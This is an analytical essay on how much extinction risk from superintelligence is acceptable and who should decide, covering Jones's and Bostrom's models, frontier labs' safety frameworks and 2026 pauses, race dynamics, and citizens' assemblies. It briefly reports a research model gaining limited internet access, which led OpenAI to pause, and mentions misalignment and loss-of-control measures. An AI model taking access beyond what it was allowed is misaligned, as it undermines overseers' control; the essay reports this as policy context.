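Suppose the value of life today, V0, is 5 in units of a year's current consumption, and AI would multiply consumption by ten. Under logarithmic utility, this adds ln 10, or about 2.3, so the value of life after the launch, V1, is 7.3 and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 5/7.3, or about 31%. If risk aversion is 2, the value of life is 6 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. V1 is then 5.9, and the limit is 1 − 5/5.9, or about 15%. Even infinite wealth would raise V1 only to 6 and the limit to 17%, whereas under logarithmic utility it would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

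This example favors AI because it assumes that living standards would not rise without it. In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, so there is less to gain from it. The table gives the highest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting in that model.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
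|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the benefit is wealth, the answer therefore depends on a single parameter. Raising it from about 1 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk from 35% to 1.9%. No data show which value applies to a tenfold rise in consumption, since economists estimate the parameter from much smaller choices about saving, work and insurance. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing that infinite wealth could otherwise justify almost any gamble. That is sensible, but it means he is partly using a judgement about acceptable risk to choose the parameter that was supposed to produce that judgement.

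Even his strictest result, a 1.9% chance of everyone dying, is loose by the standards of safety regulation. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 0.24% over the 24 years to 2050, which is about an eighth of his figure.

### What longer lives do to the answer

The last column of the table is much less sensitive to risk aversion because, in these models, an extra year of healthy life does not lose value the way a second car does. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. In the example above with risk aversion of 2, doubling the years people have left would double V1 to 11.8 and raise the acceptable risk from 15% to 58%. If people gained those years but no wealth, the acceptable risk would still be 50%.

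The case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine. Superintelligence would have to make lives much longer, and safer methods would have to be unable to do the same. If specialised medical AI could slow ageing without the danger of extinction, there would be less reason to take the risk. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could make it best to launch superintelligence considerably later, though he thinks such treatments are unlikely to arrive soon without more advanced AI.

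### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. His 2026 paper therefore surprised many of his readers. Critics often compare AI companies to people playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the comparison to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

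Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. On these figures, launching immediately lengthens the average life if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Bostrom shows that the limit would be 33% if success added only 20 years of life. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the 97% falls to about 44% and the 33% to about 15%. These limits are still very high, but they no longer support launching regardless of the danger.

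There are also options between launching now and never launching, because safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom's main model weighs that reduction against the deaths that occur during the wait. If the risk of extinction is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best launch date in his model is only about eight months away, when the risk is still nearly 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 1 person in 40 would die of other causes in the meantime, which cancels the gain.

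That death rate is too high for a short wait. Bostrom uses 1 in 40 because it matches an average of 40 years left, but it would mean about 205 million deaths a year among today's 8.2 billion people, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. The actual rate is lower because most people alive now are fairly young and will die later. With that rate, the balance comes when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes roughly ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom's reasoning still holds after this correction, but it supports much less urgency.

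In his more elaborate models, the best course is to move quickly early on and slow down near the end, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so the best time to pause is after they have built it and before they release it widely. In most of his scenarios that pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and longer if the system keeps failing safety tests. He also warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent or push the work into military or secret programmes, and he says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

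Allowing for waiting also changes Jones's results. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, and results from code corrected in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Bostrom's disclaimers did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström, who objected in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom had chosen to publish the calculation that favours haste and postpone the one that counts future generations. He also thought the published calculation replaced people's actual preferences with a sum of healthy years. He guessed that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He thought a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

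In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a complicated moral question and would not defend that part as the whole answer. He added that a patient can use an analysis of the odds and still make the final decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a less convincing defence of the surgery comparison, which the paper presents as the right way to see the problem without limiting it to readers who count only people alive today. A patient also risks only their own life, and agrees to the risk.

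### Whom the calculation counts

One commenter in the same discussion argued that if earlier generations had used Bostrom's reasoning, they would have staked everything on any slim hope of immortality, and humanity might well have died out. Bostrom's calculation is "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

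Counting future people can greatly lower the acceptable risk. Suppose that 100 more generations would follow, each as large as today's population and each living 73 years. For every person alive now, extinction would also destroy 7,300 years of later life. A successful launch still gains 1,360 years per person, but it now puts 8,700 years at stake, so the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 16%. With 1,000 generations, it is under 2%. Whether people who may never exist have such a claim on the living is a question for moral philosophy.

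Counting future people does not always favour caution, because they would benefit too if AI lengthened their lives. Jones found that when his planner gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if it also halves the death rate. The second figure is partly due to his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so that longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. When he fixed the number of births instead, doubling lifespans justified a risk of at most 50%.

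A related problem is that the models of both Jones and Bostrom let p stand for either the chance that everybody dies or the share of people who die. This makes a 30% chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of 30% of humanity, although in the second case the survivors could rebuild and have children. Jones notes that many people would not treat the two as equal, and that their view could lead to stricter limits.

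Averages hide large conflicts among people alive today. If success gave everyone 20 more years of life, an 80-year-old with 8 years left would gain on average if the risk were below 71%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25%. Wealth also divides people. In the earlier example with risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption would justify a 31% risk for someone who lives on half the average, but less than 8% for someone who lives on twice the average. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and he argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster. But this holds for poor people only if they receive the benefits, which is not guaranteed by any model or company.

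Cost-benefit analysis usually handles such conflicts by assuming that the winners could compensate the losers. This works fairly well for a new airport, where the neighbours can be paid for the noise, but no one could compensate a 20-year-old who died in a gamble that was good for the average person.

The result also depends on who weighs the benefits against the risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who wanted to survive should accept even more. The head of an AI company who hopes to live for centuries may therefore favour a launch that is too risky for everyone else, even without thinking about profit. Starr, who started this line of research, would have kept technologists out of the final decision. As Khlaaf and Myers West describe his view, the technologists' job in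 a democracy ends once they have measured the risk.

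## The view that AI developers are best placed to decide

Starr's division of labour assumes that somebody outside the laboratory could make the decision well. People who would leave it to frontier developers doubt this, because the technology changes faster than outsiders can follow. When Anthropic published its first safety rules in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A detailed law passed in 2023 would have been designed for the chat programs. Developers see a new model's abilities before anyone else, and can test it while still building it.

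Developers also learn from their own mistakes. Anthropic's policy page (2026) records that the company promised to test its models every three months, found that this rushed the work, and changed the interval to six. The company also built classifiers to meet its own rules on chemical and biological weapons. These programs screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar rules within months of Anthropic's. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, such company rules then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. On this view, governments adopt the safety requirements that companies have already worked out.

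Anthropic's Dario Amodei holds that the size of the risks from AI depends heavily on the people who build it. He writes that they can never reduce the risks to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He calls his strategy a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that careful work will be enough but hardly argues for it. He adds that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

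A developer's knowledge is a good reason to take its risk estimates seriously, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know exactly how likely a dam is to burst without knowing how much danger the people below it ought to accept.

### From a capability test to a release

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who approves a release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) works roughly like this:

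1. The company describes a threat and the ability that would make it serious. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon.
2. Staff test the model for that ability. Where the results have been unclear, Anthropic has so far applied the safeguards anyway.
3. The model gets the matching safeguards, which here include classifiers, checks on users who want exemptions, rewards for people who find ways round the controls, and security against theft.
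4. Internal experts write a risk report. It analyses the risk that remains from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. Other staff look for errors, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

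Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report every three to six months rather than one for each model. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers models that could dramatically speed up research and the redactions hide something important. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. The reviewers publish their comments but cannot block a release.

At OpenAI, staff send reports on capabilities and safeguards to an internal advisory group, which makes recommendations. The company's leaders then make "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and they may act without the group. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. In both companies, executives of the business that will sell the model accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

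The tests in step 2 are also less decisive than the scheme suggests. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

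### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

The most detailed assessment of these documents is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It grades the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation and weighted by importance. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0% for a subject that a framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two more checked them for consistency.

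Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Much of the shortfall is a choice, since a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% for stating a risk tolerance, the most risk they would accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Several described an outcome they wanted to prevent, but none specified both its severity and its probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

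Every company except Google DeepMind scored 0% on consulting outsiders, including the public, about how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned research and industry forums.

SaferAI graded companies on their written commitments rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the model documentation it had promised in its framework. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. SaferAI graded Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues say their benchmark is deliberately ambitious because AI risk management is a young field.

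The field is young, which excuses some of the low scores more than others. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a very capable model. A company can, however, ask people what risk they would accept, or write down what risk it would accept itself, without any scientific breakthrough.

A second set of grades supports the same conclusion. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in 2026, using their conduct and survey answers as well as documents. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and no company earned an A in any category.

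### Marginal risk

Several frameworks judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. This is often sensible, because withholding a new model protects nobody if it gives a would-be poisoner no more help than a model anyone can already download for free. Meta's threshold therefore applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind's framework lets the company weigh a model's added risk against what competitors have released.

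Limiting the risk that each release adds does not limit the total risk if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 2%, and a rule allows each release to add at most 1 percentage point. The first release raises the chance to 3%. The second company compares its model with a world that already contains the first, and raises the chance to 4%. After ten such releases, the chance is 12%. Each release passed the test honestly, but nobody decided to accept a 10-point increase. If the baseline had stayed at 2%, the rule would have blocked the second release.

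The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body cited by Stelling and colleagues, replies that fixed thresholds can disadvantage a careful company when its competitors use weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy is meant to limit abuse of this argument. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision, the board and the trust must approve the risk report themselves, and the company must discuss the absolute level of risk and what it has done to warn the public.

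These steps make the drift visible but do not limit it. Anthropic also defines the baseline for comparison as the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. But if rivals build faster because Anthropic does, Anthropic is causing part of that baseline, and that part may be avoidable.

### The dropped pledge and the pauses of 2026

The race argument had its clearest effect on Anthropic's rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 of the rules, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

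Anthropic gave three reasons for not keeping the pledge. Ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade outsiders that a model had reached a threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND study, for example, described the highest level of security against state-backed thieves as "currently not possible". Anthropic could technically have kept the pledge by writing easy requirements for future models, but said this would have defeated the pledge's purpose.

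The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make that case, it will match their standard before going ahead. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which the company considers likely. A later revision clarifies that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit.

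An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Many outsiders felt that the company had broken its word, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic explained its decision at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. xAI, for example, changed "would" to "may" throughout. Still, a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to act on it.

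Companies did pause later in the year, but they set the terms themselves. Prothom Alo reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. The company stopped again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now writes safety cases (structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough) and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release.

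On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, that no incident prompted it, and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

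Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the testing organisation METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic does in six months what used to take a year, and a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the six months saved.

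Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the more basic complaint that no outsider can check the pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training start, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already reported a delay to investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That disclosure is fair evidence that the pause is real, but rivals can't use it to confirm that the pause is still in force, which they would need to do before slowing down too.

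### Would a careful company that stops only lose the race?

According to the race argument, if one party pauses alone, another will build dangerous AI instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even if the whole United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, so they have no incentive to exaggerate the difficulty of stopping alone.

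In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue that the race between AI companies is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would prefer the stag, and leaves only if he expects somebody else to leave.

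The two games can differ in a single number. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher is better for the company making the choice.

| Outcome for one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference and only a penalty would change the choice. In the stag hunt, let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back scores 3q on average, and racing scores 2q + (1 − q), which is q + 1. Holding back is therefore better when q is greater than one half.

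The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will hold back. If there were five rivals, and each decided independently, the company would need to be about 87% sure of each one to be 50% sure of all five.

Public statements seem to favour the stag hunt, though a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone else to slow down, and would say so. When Amodei called for a slower pace on September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Conduct is better evidence than such statements, but it is mixed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. A company might do this because it prefers to win or because it expects nobody else to wait, and the releases fit both explanations equally well.

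Whether a company would rather win the race to superintelligence or join a shared delay probably depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is. Someone who thinks that superintelligence will very likely be safe may prefer to win, while someone who expects a one-in-ten chance of extinction has much less to gain from winning. The same applies to governments. President Trump has said that he does not want restrictions that leave America "second to China", a position that treats losing as the main danger.

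In both games a company that holds back alone gets the worst result, so the race argument is still a reason not to pause alone. But it is a poor reason to let developers decide. If each company has to continue because the others do, none of them is really choosing how much risk to accept. Anthropic comes close to admitting this in its policy, which says that third parties would probably be the best judges of whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

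Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now use competition with China to justify looser safety standards than a democracy would choose. Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed his approach to risk during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, but he did not use that race to excuse lower safety standards. Elected representatives, regulators and experts later set the limits for such technologies through public institutions. Looser standards for AI may also backfire, because a country that builds unreliable models into its defences and infrastructure gives its adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

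Their argument is mainly about military and other safety-critical uses, and they consider extinction speculative, so they would also reject Anthropic's account of the stakes. They do not refute the claim that pausing alone achieves little. But they are right that competition is no basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because "somebody else would build it" would justify a 30% risk as easily as a 1% risk.

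### Slowing down together

If the race is a stag hunt, the companies need assurance more than punishment. Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes, a role they would give to a global citizens' assembly. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds could reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government.

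Many people inside the industry also want the government to help, which undercuts the idea that insiders trust their own companies to set the pace. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,000 technology workers, along with Amodei, called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced systems. Landemore and Tang put the number of employees at more than 1,300 by late September.

In his November essay, Amodei also proposes that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which he compares to a control rod slowing the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. He still opposes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and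 because he believes companies can build it safely.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Gaming is a serious problem for the proposal because a shared limit needs a measure that rivals cannot secretly manipulate.

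Critics see regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Sacks made the same accusation about Amodei's November plan. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating firms with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

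The waiting period would be an odd way to achieve regulatory capture, since it would bind Anthropic but not small companies. The charge is stronger against licensing and testing rules, which the leading companies could help design and later competitors would have to meet.

None of these American rules would bind China. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government would pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. His office's announcement covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Many governments could sign up to these principles, but they do not limit the pace of development.

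Scher and colleagues have drafted a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run using more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Inspectors could check compliance because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

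This would let each side monitor the other, which voluntary pauses do not. It would also give up many benefits and restrict some research, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could leak sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian abuse. As algorithms improved, developers could do more while staying below the limit, so the agreement would become harder to enforce the longer governments waited. When Scher and colleagues published the draft in 2025, they wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

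## The view that citizens should deliberate and decide

Jones and Bostrom can calculate how much risk a given set of values would justify, but they cannot use economics to choose the values. People who train AI models have no special authority on whether an 80-year-old's hope of a longer life justifies endangering a 20-year-old, because that is not a technical question. Supporters of citizens' assemblies conclude that the people who will live with the result should decide, represented by a random sample who have heard from experts.

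There is also a practical argument for letting citizens decide. A slowdown would delay new medicines, and carrying on exposes everyone to danger, so somebody stands to lose a lot either way. People are more likely to put up with a decision that hurts them if they think the process was fair, and the next government will find it harder to drop a decision with that support. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause partly because nobody else had helped make it.

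### An American proposal from 1996

The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that agencies should consult the public before experts begin their work, rather than after they finish, as often happens. The council is the working arm of the US National Academies, and the study's sponsors included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Defense and two industry bodies. The sponsors wanted to know how to translate risk assessments into a form that officials and the public could use. The committee replied that translation was only part of the problem, because analysts had often studied questions that the public was not asking.

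Its opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, gives the example of nuclear waste. The federal government spent billions of dollars studying whether waste might leak from underground repositories, and the studies convinced many specialists that Yucca Mountain in Nevada was a potentially acceptable site. Most Nevadans remained unconvinced, and more research on leaks could not resolve two other issues. Opponents wanted to know why the waste should go to a state with no nuclear power plants, and nobody had made a convincing case that the country needed a permanent repository so soon.

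The committee wanted public discussion only in the rarer cases where people disagree about whether the science is adequate, whether the process is fair, or what the goals should be. Flying does not need such discussion, because passengers trust the institutions that keep it safe, even though few understand aircraft. With advanced AI, people disagree about the science, the process, and the goals.

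For such cases the committee proposed combining analysis, which uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, with deliberation, in which people exchange views, consider evidence and try to persuade each other. The book's *Principles for Risk Characterization* describes the relationship as "deliberation frames analysis, analysis informs deliberation".

| Questions for analysis | Questions for deliberation |
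|---|---|
| How much does a model help a novice to make a biological weapon? | Which harms should count, besides deaths? |
| How far does a safeguard reduce the chance of misuse? | How much risk is a given benefit worth? |
| How wide is the range of credible estimates? | If the range runs from 1% to 30%, who gets the benefit of the doubt? |
| How many lives would a year's delay cost? | Does it matter if the people who gain are not the people most at risk? |

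Citizens' deliberation alternates with expert analysis. Citizens might ask whether specialised medical AI could provide most of the hoped-for cures. Analysts would investigate, and the citizens would then decide how much risk to take. Other questions should stay with specialists throughout. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly is poorly suited to working out why an AI system failed, because the work needs specialised knowledge and sharing the details could be dangerous.

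The committee's chapter *Deliberation* gives three reasons for including the public. The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to take part. The substantive reason is that they know things analysts do not, such as local conditions that show an assumption to be unrealistic. The instrumental reason is that they are more likely to accept the outcome if they have taken part.

The committee still wanted an agency, rather than citizens, to make the decision once deliberation had improved everyone's understanding. It wanted experts, officials and affected groups to take part in that deliberation, rather than a random sample of the public. It also admitted that little was known systematically about what worked, that better understanding does not necessarily lead to better decisions, and that the process could take time and money. *Understanding Risk* therefore offers good support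 for letting citizens shape the questions, but weaker support for letting an assembly settle them.

### How an assembly works

Organisers first choose participants by lot. In 2024 Taiwan's government wanted advice on fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Tang recalls that it sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, then chose a statistically representative group of 447 people.

Organisers need the second draw because most people ignore the invitation, and those who accept are not typical. Suppose organisers write to 20,000 people and 800 volunteer. Of these, 440 (55%) have degrees, compared with 35% of the population. For an assembly of 100, the organisers draw 35 members from the 440 graduates and 65 from the other 360 volunteers. A graduate volunteer then has about a 1 in 13 chance of a seat, while a non-graduate has a better than 1 in 6 chance. Organisers apply similar quotas for age,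 sex and region. Pay and childcare also help by letting people accept who would otherwise have to refuse.

Quotas correct only for what the organisers measure. In this example 96% of the people invited did not volunteer, and they may care less about AI or trust the government less than those who did. Organisers can ask volunteers how worried they are about AI and balance the assembly on that as well, provided a good survey shows how worried the public is.

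Members then receive a briefing, ideally approved by a panel with people from each side of the dispute. They question experts, and in a well-run assembly they can call their own witnesses. This takes time, and the Global Citizens' Assembly gave 100 participants more than 40 hours to learn about climate policy, according to Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

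Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where quieter members find it easier to speak. Taiwan used tables of ten with an AI facilitator, and participants had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go further.

Finally the members vote. *AI governance*, by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, recommends looking for common ground that a supermajority supports. One reason to require a supermajority is that a randomly chosen group may not match the public. If 55% of the public would refuse a certain risk, and discussion changed nobody's mind, a random group of 100 would still lack a majority for refusal about 18% of the time. A two-thirds rule makes it rare for a side to win by chance. If the public were evenly split, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such assemblies would reach 67 votes for refusal.

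But a supermajority rule gives great power to whoever chooses the default. If 60% of the public wanted to refuse a risk, an assembly would reach 67 votes against it only about 9% of the time unless discussion won people over. With the same public opinion, a release would usually go ahead if it took 67 votes to stop it, but almost never if it took 67 votes to permit it. An assembly on AI risk would have to settle the default first. In nuclear power and aviation, the operator has to show that a plant or aircraft is safe, which favours requiring the votes for permission.

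What happens next depends on the assembly's powers. An advisory assembly makes recommendations that a government may reject, preferably with reasons. An agenda-setting assembly can require a parliamentary debate or a public vote on a proposal, but does not control the outcome. A binding assembly makes the decision itself.

### Four proposals from 2026

The proposals for AI differ mainly in these powers. Landemore has long argued for giving randomly chosen citizens more power. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for an assembly on AI, and her September 2026 proposal with Tang concerns the pace of frontier AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that Americans select "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and directives a model should follow. *Toward Representative AI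 Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes wider consultation rather than one new body. The Citizens' Track is a campaign to give ordinary people a place in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations opened in Geneva in July.

| Proposal | Members | Mandate | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly | People who represent humanity's diversity, independent of AI companies and national governments | The pace of frontier AI | Assurance to each side that the others are holding back |
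| People's AI Constitution Council | 100 Americans chosen by lot for two-year terms | Select three constitutions | Federal contracts only for models trained on one of the three |
| Representative governance | The public, through assemblies, panels and online tools | Set values and priorities for experts to put into practice | Consultative |
| Citizens' Track | Community assemblies in many countries, later perhaps a transnational one | Bring public views to the UN Dialogue | Advisory, with some influence on the agenda |

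Independence matters most for the global assembly. Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies inside a race between countries, and say that American companies use the race between countries to resist rules on their own. A body appointed by either Washington or Beijing could not reassure the other. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had already hoped that a global assembly could moderate the rivalry. But people chosen by lot cannot tell by themselves whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. They would rely on inspectors, so the assembly would reassure a government only if that government also trusted the inspectors. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to disagree with their rulers.

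Frazier gives the most detailed design. AI companies and research organisations could submit constitutions, as could any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. A council would spend three months learning about AI before choosing a constitution. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would screen the proposed constitutions for undue risks and could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Companies could ignore the council's choice, but would lose federal business.

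This is a real penalty that one government could apply without a treaty. But the council would influence residual risk only indirectly, because its members would decide how a model should behave, not how large a chance of failure is acceptable. A company could train a model on an approved constitution and still protect the model poorly against theft, or find that it did not reliably follow the constitution.

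Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, wants the public to define values and priorities while experts handle the technical work and matters "beyond public view", such as national security. That exception is large, because biological weapons and cyberattacks are national security matters and make up much of the risk. He argues that consultation builds trust, citing Tang's finding that Taiwanese citizens' trust increased from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government adopted new digital tools and ways of communicating. Much else changed in Taiwan during those years, so it is unclear from these figures how much consultation contributed.

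The Citizens' Track starts from existing local efforts. Its supporters have collected case studies of more than 80 public exercises on AI, with over 200,000 participants, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The formats range from short community conversations to formal assemblies, as Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* explains. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls for "docking points", set occasions on which international bodies would hear and respond to the results, and for someone to track what became of the public's suggestions. In September 2026 the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The UN Dialogue is a place for discussion, so even full access to it would not give citizens the power to stop a release.

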